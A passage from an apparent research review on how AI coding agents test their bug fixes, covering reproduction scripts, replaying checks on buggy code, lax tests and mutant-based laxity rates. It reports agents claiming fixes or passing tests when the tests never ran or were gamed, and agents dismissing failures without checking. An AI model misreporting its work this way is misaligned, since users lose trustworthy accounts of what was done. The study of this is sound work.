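2. It writes `reproduce_issue.py`, which prints the result for `[1,2,3,4]` next to the text "Expected: 2.5". The script prints 3, so the bug is there.
3. It edits the function but uses the double slash, which rounds down.
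4. It reruns the script, which now prints 2. The script ends without an error, as it did before the edit, so the model has to notice that 2 is not 2.5. Suppose that it does, and corrects the slash.
5. It writes `test_edge_cases.py`, which prints the results for `[5]` and `[1,3]` and contains an assertion or two.
6. It runs the project's existing tests for this file, and they pass.
7. It may delete the two temporary files, and then it submits the patch.

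If the model had overlooked the wrong value in step 4, the edge cases in step 5 would not have revealed the bug. The median of `[1,3]` is 2 with either `/` or `//`, and `[5]` has an odd length, so its median requires no division. Only the script from step 2 ran on the buggy version.

A real run usually has more steps than this list. Chen and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent called GPT-5.2 about 20 times per task on average, and Kimi K2 Thinking about 47 times.

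### Whether the scripts reproduce the bug

*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compares enforced and recommended testing on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Agentless, AutoCodeRover and MASAI follow fixed stages, while SWE-agent and OpenHands let the model choose each action. The runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, both released in 2024, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

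The agents with fixed stages, which require a reproduction script, wrote one for practically every task. SWE-agent did so for 82% to 93% of the tasks on which it produced a patch, even though Ceka and colleagues counted any new Python file that it created and ran as a reproduction script. But judging by the messages in the agents' own logs, the scripts from Agentless and SWE-agent triggered the bug on only 41% to 57% of tasks.

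A wrong fix could still pass a script that triggered the bug. SWE-agent's patch passed its own script but failed the hidden tests on about 17% to 30% of tasks, depending on the model and the difficulty. For Agentless, the rate was 4% to 5%. Ceka and colleagues attribute the lower rate to its fixed stages, but its patches also passed their own scripts less often, which left fewer chances for this error.

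The researchers also tried to improve the scripts, using Agentless with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 of the tasks. The model wrote 30 tests for each issue with the usual prompt, then another 30 when also given a list of the files, functions and lines most likely to contain the bug. With the list, the number of tests that triggered the bug rose from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. It rose from 1 of 30 to all 30 on one SymPy issue, but fell from 17 to 9 on one Django issue. In a separate experiment with different sampling settings, no test triggered the bug for 11 of the 50 issues, which the researchers attribute to vague descriptions. Writing more tests doesn't help much when the bug report lacks the necessary information.

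Choosing which existing tests to run is a separate problem, because a large project has thousands of tests and most have nothing to do with the bug. Ceka and colleagues checked whether the test files an agent ran included any that the benchmark uses to detect broken behaviour. AutoCodeRover, which runs all tests by default, always included one. Agentless did so in 45% of cases and MASAI in only 4%, although MASAI ran some existing tests on more than 85% of tasks. Agents resolved more of the tasks on which they ran a relevant test file. This correlation doesn't show that running those tests helped, because an agent that has found the right part of the code is also more likely to find its tests.

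### How often six models write test files

Newer models make different choices when the scaffold leaves testing to them. Chen and colleagues studied 5,000 runs under mini-SWE-agent, where the model works entirely through shell commands. Of these, 3,000 were public runs of six models from late 2025 on all 500 Verified tasks, using the scaffold's default prompt. The researchers produced the other 2,000 with altered prompts.

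To find the tests, they searched each run for commands that wrote a complete Python file whose name begins with "test" or ends in "_test.py" or "tests.py". In the invented run above, this rule would count `test_edge_cases.py` but not `reproduce_issue.py`. It also misses the project's existing tests and any checks that the model types directly into the command line. The results therefore show how often models create files with conventional test names, not how much checking they do overall.

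| Model | Tasks resolved | Tasks with a new test file | Average number of files on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.7 |

GPT-5.2 created a test file on only 12 of the 500 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 418, yet GPT-5.2 resolved nearly as many tasks. The three models that wrote test files most often resolved the fewest tasks. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that writing tests lowers the success rate. Five of the six models wrote test files more often on the tasks they resolved than on those they did not, though most of the differences were small. For DeepSeek, the rates were 92.3% and 82.5%.

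Agents usually start writing tests well into a run and continue until late in it. Across all models, the first test file appeared on average 41% of the way through resolved runs and 37% of the way through unresolved ones. In both groups, agents last wrote to a test file about 80% of the way through. Gemini 3 Pro started latest, just past the halfway point, and finished writing its tests soon after. MiniMax M2 spread its test writing over more than half of the run. These figures do not show whether agents wrote a test before or after they first edited the buggy code.

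The models ran their test files an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed to resolve and 4.8 times on tasks they resolved, probably because a model keeps testing when a bug is hard. About a fifth of the runs in each group ended with an error code. Besides a failing test, an error code can come from another command in the same action or from a problem in the environment.

### Prints and assertions

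The contents of the test files help explain why errors are rare. Chen and colleagues analysed the test files of five models, leaving out GPT-5.2 because it wrote so few. They counted assertions and *value-revealing prints*, which are print statements that show values computed while the program runs. They did not count prints of fixed text, such as "Expected: 3". The files contained 44,196 value-revealing prints and 8,796 assertions, about five prints for every assertion. Prints outnumbered assertions for all five models, on both resolved and unresolved tasks.

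Depending on the model, 70% to 78% of print statements showed a result, an intermediate value or part of an object. Another 19% to 25% reported an error or whether an operation had succeeded, and the rest summarised a property such as length or shape. Many of these "test files" are therefore closer to reproduction scripts. The agents' tools may partly explain this. Ceka and colleagues found that the agents they studied had basic commands for viewing files, editing them and running code, but no debugger, a tool that can pause a program and show its variables. Without one, printing a value is the easiest way to see it.

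The assertions were stricter than the large number of prints might suggest:

| What the assertion checks | Example | Share of all assertions |
|---|---|---|
| An exact value or structure | `output == expected` | 57% |
| A property of the result | `key in mapping` | 20% |
| That something exists or has the right type | `x is not None` | 18% |
| A range, an approximate value or an expected exception | `0 <= score <= 1` | 5% |

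Exact comparisons made up more than half of the assertions for every model, from 51.5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 59.7% for DeepSeek. An exact comparison is useful only if its expected value is correct, but Chen and colleagues classified assertions by form and did not check those values. They also did not establish that every assertion they counted ran.

### Asking for more test files, or fewer

For the remaining 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt and repeated all 500 tasks with four of the models. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that could run. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek, which already wrote many test files, they removed the advice about testing edge cases and told them not to create any new test files or scripts.

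The models followed these instructions to different degrees. GPT-5.2 started writing test files on 93.2% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 36.8%, nearly all of the tasks where it had written none. Kimi K2 Thinking stopped writing them on 68.0% of tasks and DeepSeek on 74.6%.

The table compares each model's results with its earlier runs. *Tokens* are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of a run. The interval shows which differences in the share of resolved tasks are reasonably compatible with the data.

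| Model | New instruction | Tasks resolved | 95% interval, in percentage points | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write a test file | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test file | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no test files | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no test files | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

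None of the differences in resolved tasks is statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. The changes in token use are significant for every model except Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as many tokens because it made 35% fewer calls and each call was shorter. The scaffold resends the whole history at every step, so each test a model writes and runs also adds tokens to every later step.

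These results show that the models can save a lot of tokens by writing fewer test files, and that any resulting drop in resolved tasks is too small for this experiment to measure reliably. The interval for Kimi K2 Thinking extends from 32 fewer resolved tasks to 6 more, so the experiment does not rule out a loss of 32 tasks out of 500, which would matter to most users. Both models that had to stop writing tests also resolved somewhat fewer tasks, as one would expect if the tests helped a little.

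The models could also still run the project's existing tests or type a quick check into the command line, and Chen and colleagues did not count either. Some models ignored the instruction and still wrote test files, including Kimi K2 Thinking on 151 tasks and DeepSeek on 73. So the experiment compares writing more test files with writing fewer, rather than testing with no testing.

Each model attempted each task only once with each prompt, so it is hard to separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.2 resolved 359 tasks with each prompt, but 27 of the tasks in each set were not in the other. Some of the earlier runs also used a slightly older scaffold version or accessed the model through a different provider.

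On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it lost 49 that it had previously resolved and gained 28, a net loss of 21. On the other 127 tasks, where its test writing hardly changed, it gained 20 and lost 8, a net gain of 12. Giving up tests might have caused the net loss on the larger group, but the net gain on the smaller one suggests that changes of this size can occur for other reasons.

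The experiment also changed only whether the models wrote test files, not how good the files were. If few of the checks could have caught the bug, removing them would do little harm, even if a well-chosen test would have helped.

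## How many passing checks would have caught the bug

A passing check supports a fix only if the same check would have failed on the buggy version. Chen and colleagues counted test files and assertions but did not rerun the tests on the old code. Xu and Wu reran thousands of checks on both the buggy version and the gold fix. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the buggy version and so could not have caught the bug.

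### Replaying a check on three versions

Xu and Wu's program follows an agent through a run and does the following:

1. It waits until the agent first edits the project's own code. From then on it intercepts every command and decides whether the command is a check. Runs of the project's tests count as checks, as do scripts that pass or fail by themselves and scripts that print output for the model to read.
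2. It saves the command, the output and the state of all files at that moment.
3. It separates the agent's test code from the agent's fix, and keeps the test code together with any helper files and data the test needs.
4. It sets up three fresh copies of the project: the buggy version, the candidate fix as it stood when the agent ran the check, and the gold fix. It adds the test code to each copy and runs the command once.
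5. It compares the results with the one the agent saw, and assigns the check one of seven roles.

The program has to remove the agent's fix to recreate the buggy version, and this can make a test fail regardless of what it asserts. For example, if the agent moves the median calculation into a new function, `average_middle`, and writes a test that imports it, the import fails on the buggy version. Xu and Wu set such checks aside instead of counting them as having detected the bug. They keep checks where the agent runs an existing project test and adds no test code, because choosing which test to run is also part of checking a fix.

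One of the researchers labelled 111 commands by hand to test whether the program recognised checks correctly. The program's labels matched the researcher's on 92.8% of them, and the researchers then used the mismatches to correct the program.

The table lists the seven roles and shows where the six median tests from earlier would fit. The candidate fix is the one with `//`, which returns 2 for `[1,2,3,4]`.

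| Role | Result the agent saw | On the buggy version | On the gold fix | Median example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-aligned bug-discriminating | pass | fail | pass | test 4: `!= 3` |
| Candidate-specific | pass | fail | fail | test 3: `== 2` |
| Regression-only | pass | pass | pass | test 1: a list of odd length |
| Misleading | pass | pass | fail | test 2: the result is an integer |
| Diagnostic negative | fail | any | any | test 5: `== 2.5`, and test 6: a misspelled import |
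| Flaky | pass, but the replay on the same code fails | any | any | a test that needs an unreliable network connection |
| Not comparable | pass | no usable result on the buggy version, the gold fix or both | | a test that imports `average_middle` |

Only test 5 exposes the wrong division, yet it has the same role as the broken test 6. This is reasonable because neither test gives the agent a passing result to rely on. If the agent corrects the division and reruns test 5, the new result counts as gold-aligned.

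An agent's own edit can also make a check fail. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a Django task in which the agent edited a function that Django's test runner calls at startup. The edit used a name the agent had not imported. The runner therefore stopped before reaching either of the two selected tests, but the agent still reported the bug as fixed.

Test 4 gets the best role although it accepts the candidate's wrong answer. The replay shows that a check separates the buggy version from the gold fix, but not how many wrong fixes the check would accept. Gao found a real case of a test accepting a wrong fix in another Django issue. Django wraps the output stream of its commands in its own object, and calling `flush()` on this wrapper did nothing when it should have sent out any text still waiting. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, added a flush to every write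 but left `flush()` itself broken. The developers' test writes a message, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks that the underlying stream was flushed at some point. The writes had already flushed it, so the test passed.

Another model repaired `flush()` properly. For both repairs, the developers' test failed on the buggy version and passed on the candidate and the gold fix. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the call to `flush()`, only the wrong repair failed. The wrong repair also crashed on output objects that can write but have no `flush()`, which had worked before. This is a single issue, and Gao does not present it as a refutation of Xu and Wu's method, but it means that their count of good checks includes some lax ones.

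### How the checks divide

Xu and Wu used 110 tasks from 64 Python projects. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub issues from after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol attempted each task six times, twice under each of three conditions that differed in the messages it received. Of the 660 planned runs, 643 finished. These runs contained 3,730 checks, about six per run.

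| Role | Checks | Share of all checks | Share of comparable passing checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-aligned bug-discriminating | 1,007 | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Candidate-specific | 370 | 9.9% | 14.5% |
| Regression-only | 1,141 | 30.6% | 44.8% |
| Misleading | 30 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Diagnostic negative | 797 | 21.4% | – |
| Not comparable | 370 | 9.9% | – |
| Flaky | 15 | 0.4% | – |

The 46.0% consists of the regression-only and misleading checks. Most of these were still worth running, because misleading checks were rare and a regression-only check can show that the edit has broken nothing else. The figure covers all three conditions, including one in which the agent got feedback on its checks, so it is probably slightly higher for agents working without that feedback.

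The problem is more serious when an agent submits a patch after at least one comparable passing check, and every such check also passes on the buggy version. Xu and Wu call this *evidence-inadequate closure*. It happened in 23.8% of the runs without added messages. In another 72.9%, at least one passing check failed on the buggy version, though many of these runs also had checks that passed on it.

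The 72.9% is generous because it includes runs whose only such checks were candidate-specific. Of the 1,377 checks that failed on the buggy version and passed on the candidate, 26.9% failed on the gold fix. An agent could therefore rerun its check on the old code, see the expected failure, and still have a test that the developers' fix would not pass. Some of these tests may be defensible, since a bug can have several valid fixes and a gold fix can be incomplete. Others, such as test 3, encode the agent's mistake.

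Sorting the checks this way helps predict whether the fix is correct. Xu and Wu built a statistical model to predict which runs would resolve their task. Given one resolved and one unresolved run, a version that used only general information about the tasks ranked the resolved one higher 52% of the time, which is about chance. Adding information about the run's evidence raised the rate to 69%. This is a correlation, and an easy bug may make both a good check and a correct fix more likely.

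### Telling the agent how its check fared

A scaffold could replay each passing check on the old code automatically and give the agent the result. Xu and Wu tested this in the three conditions:

- In the *baseline*, the agent received no extra messages.
- In the *reminder* condition, it received a general message after each new passing check. The message pointed out that a passing check may cover only part of the issue, and asked the agent to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported behaviour.
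- In the *feedback* condition, the scaffold first replayed the check on the buggy version. The agent then learned that the check had passed there too, that it had failed there, or that the comparison had not worked. The rest of the message resembled the reminder.

The reminder matters because any interruption might make an agent more careful. Xu and Wu matched the two kinds of message in length and structure, so a difference in their effects should come from the replay result.

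| Share of runs | Baseline | Reminder | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted with only checks that also pass on the buggy version | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| At least one passing check that fails on the buggy version | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Task resolved | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Feedback reduced evidence-inadequate submissions by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9). It still lowered the rate when Xu and Wu left out any one project, and when they assumed the least favourable outcomes for runs that had failed for technical reasons. With the reminder alone, the rate was about 3 points lower than the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance.

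Feedback did not detectably help the agent fix more bugs. The difference in resolved tasks between feedback and reminder was 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.7 to +4.7. One likely reason is that many of the better checks confirmed a fix that was already right. When the fix was wrong, a new check could still pass. In the median example, an agent that learns that test 1 passes on the old code might replace it with test 3 or test 4, which both fail on the old code, as required, but pass on the wrong fix.

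The replays took a median of 11 seconds per run. Runs with feedback used about 1.07 million tokens on average, compared with 0.96 million in the baseline. Before the experiment, Xu and Wu set 10 points as the smallest reduction that would matter in practice. Their estimate of 7.8 is below that, but the interval contains 10, so it is unclear whether the effect is large enough.

Two smaller experiments used 20 of the same tasks. In one, the scaffold required the agent to write a plan and to complete a verification phase before submitting. Without feedback messages, only 8.3% of these runs ended with inadequate evidence, compared with 18.9% on the same tasks in the ordinary scaffold, so there was little left for feedback to improve. A required verification phase may achieve much of what the messages do, though the two scaffolds also differ in other ways.

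The other experiment used a different OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, in the ordinary scaffold. Its baseline rate was much higher, at 40.5%. The reminder lowered the rate by 7.5 points. Adding the replay result had no detectable further effect, but with so few tasks, the interval for that effect runs from a 16-point benefit to a 21-point harm. A developer who wants an improvement without running replays could reasonably start with the reminder.

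Both models come from one company and all the tasks are in Python. Xu and Wu also ignored everything the agent ran before its first edit, so they missed reproduction scripts that it never ran again. This omission probably matters more for some models than others. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked at tasks that agents resolved both with and without permission to run code. When allowed to run code, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran a test or script before its first edit on 55% of these tasks, while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did so on only 6% with GPT-5.2.

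The method also relies on pass and fail results, so it works better for assertions than for scripts that only print values and finish without an error on every version of the code.

### What a passing result predicts

A user who asks an agent to fix a bug normally has no known correct fix to rerun the checks on. The user gets a report that the agent's tests pass. That report would be useful if fixes were clearly more likely to be right when the agent's own tests passed.

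Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that agents failed to resolve both with and without being able to run code. When agents could freely use tests and scripts, 81% of Claude Code's failures that included any check, and all of Codex's, had at least one check pass after the first edit. These percentages are rough. The Claude Code figure is based on 84 failed tasks, but the resolve rates in the same paper imply only 69 failures. The condition is also easy to meet, because any working test in the project would count as a passing check.

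The share of individual checks that passed gives a fairer comparison. For Claude Code, it was 48.6% on resolved tasks and 40.7% on unresolved ones. For Codex, it was slightly higher on unresolved tasks (55.6%) than on resolved ones (51.7%). OpenCode, an open-source agent running the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had a passing check in only 11% of its failed runs with checks, so its tests gave it at least some warning.

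Two larger studies directly compare the agent's last test results with hidden tests. Both ask agents to build or change features from written specifications, so their numbers may not carry over exactly to bug reports. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models sequences of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started in a new conversation, with the code as the agent had left it after the previous request. The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. These figures imply that about 9% of submissions without a passing run failed, so a passing run hardly lowered the risk.

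In a separate sample of 300 failed and 300 accepted submissions from five models, the last test run before submission had passed in 78% of the failures and 73% of the successes. The agents had written tests in 22% of the failures and 10% of the successes. A model is likely to write more tests when a request is difficult, so writing them probably did not cause the failures. In at least 43 of the 300 failures, a test that later failed in the hidden grading had already appeared in the agent's own output, and it was failing the last time it appeared there.

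The other study, *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers 73 features in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Ten agents built each feature in two to ten stages. An agent kept the same conversation throughout, but nobody told it whether it had passed the hidden tests. At the end of 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run had passed.

| Situation at the end of a stage | Share that passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour |
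|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| The agent's last test run passed | 52.7% |
| The agent's last test run failed | 45.2% |
| The agent's last test run passed, but the previous stage had failed the hidden tests | 24.5% |

Easy stages could produce both more passing test runs and more correct code, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same task. The difference was still small, with correct code 52.9% of the time after a passing run and 47.9% after a failing one. The last row of the table shows that a passing run can be misleading when the earlier code contains a mistake. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and its tests rarely rechecked the earlier stages.

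The tests may still have been useful while the agent was working, despite the weak link. An agent usually keeps editing until its tests pass. If test 5 fails and the agent corrects the slash, the final result is a pass like any other, even though the test led to the correct fix. By the end of a run, the agent has often fixed the mistakes its tests could catch, leaving those they don't cover.

Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent started from correct code, tested every requirement and saw its tests pass, but its code still failed the hidden tests. This can happen when a test exercises the right behaviour but expects the wrong result. In just over half of the 239 stages, the code had wrong logic or the agent had misread the specification. In about a quarter, the agent had missed a case or implemented only part of the request.

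Unfair hidden tests do not appear to be the cause. In 34 of 60 such stages sampled, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed. In another 12, the expectation followed from the specification, and in the remaining 14 it followed from the existing code. Cuadron and Gupta did find some unfair tests in their benchmark. A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

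### Failing results that agents dismiss

Agents often explain away failing tests. In FEATUREARC, 367 stages ended with a failing test run. In 321 of them, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. It had checked this claim by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those stages. Xu and Wu automated the same check for passing tests.

Comparing test results with and without the edits does not help if the agent draws the wrong conclusion. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's cases, Claude Fable 5 had to add a method to a Python library called lkml. When it ran the project's tests, two failed. It reran them without its edits and correctly found that they had already been failing. The tests were out of date because an earlier request had changed the output format they expected, and the updated tests were hidden. The agent changed the code to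 satisfy the old tests anyway, which broke two working features, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

### Removing the checks, or adding an outside one

If an agent's own results are such weak evidence, removing them should do little harm. Chen and colleagues only discouraged agents from writing test files, and the agents could still run existing tests. Lin and colleagues went further in one condition, telling agents not to run tests or project scripts and not installing the packages the projects needed. In another, agents could run whatever they liked. The table shows the share of tasks agents resolved out of 100 from each benchmark.

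| Agent | Benchmark | No running of tests or scripts | No restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 13% | 14% |

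The average difference for the two commercial agents was 1.25 points. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens under the ban. It sometimes ran the banned commands anyway, but it still resolved 63% of the Verified tasks when Lin and colleagues blocked those commands outright.

None of the differences is statistically significant, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit in most rows. Only the estimate for Codex on Verified is precise enough to show that the true difference is probably under 5 points. The fixes for these bugs have also been public for years, so models may need tests less here than on unfamiliar code.

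After the tests pass, agents also do a lot of work that doesn't change the patch. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, followed Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, through tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After a project's tests first passed, the model issued another 18 commands on average. In mini-SWE-agent these commands accounted for 42% of the cost of runs that reached a passing test, and in 80% to 87% of cases the agent then submitted the patch it already had. Ending the run once the tests had passed twice on the same patch cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of tasks resolved by 1 percentage point, though the experiment could not rule out a drop of more than 2 points.

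Reliable outside feedback has a clearer effect on the code. When a submission failed the hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that external verification had failed and allowed it one repair attempt. Depending on the model, agents repaired 29% to 45% of the failures. Naming the failing tests raised the rate from about 30% to 46% for GPT-5.6 and to 47% for Kimi K3. When agents got the message without test names throughout a sequence of 20 requests, the average share of sequences that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59%. But for every model, the share of sequences in which a working feature broke at some point also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

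Xu and Wu told the agent whether its check was relevant to the bug, which led to better checks but about the same number of correct fixes. Cuadron and Gupta instead told the agent that its code was wrong, which nobody can know without a trustworthy test. Asking a second model to review the code was a poor substitute for such a test. When each of the ten models judged finished implementations, half of which were correct, the verdicts were right 53% of the time.

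## Fail-to-pass tests that accept wrong fixes

A lax test such as `median([1,2,3,4]) != 3` counts as fail-to-pass even though it accepts a candidate fix that wrongly returns 2 instead of 2.5. Several research groups have measured how many wrong fixes such tests accept and whether agents do better with stricter tests.

### Three tests for one SymPy bug

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes a real bug that shows the same problem. SymPy's printer, which turns formulas into text, left out the brackets around denominators of the form 1/X. This changes the meaning of the formula. For example, 6/(1/2) is 12, but 6/1/2 is 3. The printer decides whether to add brackets by checking the denominator's type, and this check recognised too few types. The gold fix widens the check. A plausible wrong fix simplifies the formula before printing it, which removes the 1/X denominator from the user's example but leaves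 the faulty check in place, so other formulas can still print wrongly.

All three tests below fail on the buggy version:

| Test | What it requires | Gold fix | Wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | the exact correct text for two formulas | pass | fail |
| Lax | any text other than the known wrong one | pass | pass |
| Misaligned | the simplified formula, `c*(a**3+b)` | fail | pass |

The lax test has the same weakness as `!= 3` because it rules out only the output the user reported. The misaligned test resembles `== 2` because it expects the wrong fix's output. The fail-to-pass criterion excludes the misaligned test but gives the lax and rigorous tests the same score.

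### Counting the wrong fixes that a test accepts

To tell lax tests from rigorous ones, *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* borrows an old idea from software testing. A *mutant* is a deliberately altered version of a program, and a good test should fail on it. Here the mutants are altered versions of the gold fix. The measurement works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5-mini, receives the gold fix, the generated test and the developers' test, and writes 280 altered fixes for the bug.
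2. A program runs both tests on every altered fix.
3. It counts the altered fixes that pass both tests, only the generated test, only the developers' test, or neither.
4. It divides the number that pass only the generated test by the total. This is the *laxity rate*.

The model writes 56 of the altered fixes freely and 56 under each of four instructions:

- *Symptom suppression* hides the signal that the test looks for, for example by catching an error and ignoring it.
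- *Incomplete fix* repairs only some of the affected places or cases.
- *Input-specific shortcut* returns the right answer for the test's own input and leaves the buggy code in place for everything else.
- *Behaviour substitution* replaces the central operation with a similar one, such as `>=` for `>`.

Suppose we do the calculation with ten altered fixes for the median bug, where the generated test is `median([1,2,3,4]) != 3` and the developers' test is `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5`.

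| What the altered fix does with a list of even length | Result for `[1,2,3,4]` | Generated test | Developers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| divides with `//`, which rounds down | 2 | pass | fail |
| returns the lower middle entry | 2 | pass | fail |
| lacks a pair of brackets, so it halves only one entry | 3.5 | pass | fail |
| averages the wrong two entries | 3.5 | pass | fail |
| rounds the average up | 3 | fail | fail |
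| takes the average only if the list has two entries | 3 | fail | fail |
| stops with an error | none | fail | fail |
| returns 2.5 for this exact list, but is still wrong for others | 2.5 | pass | pass |
| averages all the entries | 2.5 | pass | pass |
| averages the middle two without sorting the list first | 2.5 | pass | pass |

The counts fill a two-by-two table:

| | Passes the developers' test | Fails the developers' test |
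|---|---|---|
| Passes the generated test | 3 | 4 |
| Fails the generated test | 0 | 3 |

The test's laxity rate is 4/10, or 0.4. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* classifies fail-to-pass tests with a rate of at least 0.202 as lax and the rest as rigorous, so this test is lax. A generated test identical to the developers' test would have a rate of 0.

The cutoff of 0.202 is the median rate of the 1,104 fail-to-pass tests in the study, so half of them are lax by definition. The spread of the rates is more informative. The rate was below 0.05 for 315 tests and 0.5 or higher for 260, nearly a quarter.

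These rates do not estimate how often an agent's own wrong fix would pass. The model sees both tests, unlabeled, and has to write a fix that passes one and fails the other, so it is searching for weaknesses in the tests. An agent's ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. The method can also miss kinds of mistake that the model doesn't produce.

The laxity rate is also limited by using the developers' test as its standard. In the median example, three wrong fixes pass both tests, so they don't count towards laxity. If the generated test also required `median([4,1,3,2])` to equal `median([1,2,3,4])`, it would reject the fix that doesn't sort, because that fix returns 2 for the first list and 2.5 for the second. The fix would then move to the lower left cell of the table, which *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* interprets as the rejection of a valid repair. The four fixes in the upper right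 cell give the same wrong answer for both lists, so they would still pass. The laxity rate would therefore stay at 0.4, even though the generated test would catch a mistake that the developers' test misses.

Developers' tests sometimes miss real mistakes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of a popular bug-fixing benchmark and found that about one in five AI-written fixes that passed the original tests was wrong.

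### What happens when an agent gets the test

A lax test might still help an agent, because it reproduces the bug and shows roughly where to look. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* checked this using published tests from four generators (LogicStar's system, e-Otter++, AssertFlip and OpenHands). A fixing agent, OpenHands with GPT-5-mini, received each test with its bug report and was told to confirm that the test failed, then change the code until it passed. The same agent also tried to fix each bug without a supplied test, though its prompt still recommended writing a reproduction script. The paper graded all the fixes with the developers' hidden tests.

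With a rigorous test, the agent resolved 75.8% of the bugs, compared with 67.3% of the same bugs without one. With a lax test, it resolved 69.5%, the same as without one. With a misaligned test, it resolved 40.9%, compared with 44.5% without one. The table shows the change in percentage points for each generator, with the number of tests in brackets.

| Source of the tests | Rigorous | Lax | Misaligned |
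|---|---|---|---|
| LogicStar | +13.8 (196) | +0.2 (181) | −9.4 (53) |
| e-Otter++ | +6.4 (156) | −3.4 (116) | −3.9 (154) |
| OpenHands | +4.9 (123) | +2.2 (134) | +0.7 (140) |
| AssertFlip | +5.2 (77) | −3.3 (121) | −12.6 (127) |
| All four | +8.5 (552) | 0.0 (552) | −3.6 (474) |

Rigorous tests helped more than lax ones for every generator, although LogicStar's tests account for more than half of the overall gain. The result doesn't depend much on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, the gains were 8.6 points for rigorous tests and 2.5 for lax ones, and with a cutoff of 0.5 they were 5.6 and 0.0.

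The harm from misaligned tests is less certain. The figures for the four generators imply an overall drop of about 5.5 points, not 3.6, and *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* does not explain the difference. Even without a test, the agent resolved far fewer of the bugs that had misaligned tests, so the reports for those bugs may simply be harder to understand. The agent attempted each bug only once without a test, and the same bug can appear in the table up to four times, so there is less independent evidence than the number of tests suggests.

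The gain from rigorous tests is also partly circular. A test counts as rigorous if it mostly agrees with the developers' test, which is also the test used to grade the fix. An agent with a rigorous test therefore has a fair approximation of the grading test. That is useful if the grading test describes correct behaviour well, but the experiment can't show whether the fixes were also better in ways the grading test doesn't check.

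Giving agents the developers' tests shows roughly how much better tests could help. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Mutation* with five models on SWE-bench Verified. The models resolved 10 to 18 percentage points more tasks than they did with tests they had written themselves. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, went from 63.8% to 81.6%, so it still failed on nearly a fifth of the tasks even with the grading tests available.

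### CoHarden's hardening loop

An agent working on a new bug has no gold fix to alter and no developers' test to compare with. CoHarden, the system that *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* proposes, uses the agent's current fix and previous test instead. The agent first writes a reproduction test without touching the code. The next steps repeat for up to five rounds:

1. The agent writes or revises a fix and may strengthen the test. The test has to fail on the old code and pass with the fix.
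2. A model writes up to 12 altered versions of the current fix, three for each of the four targeted instructions.
3. A program runs the current test and the previous one on every altered version. It computes the share that pass the current test but failed the previous one, which shows whether the test has become weaker.
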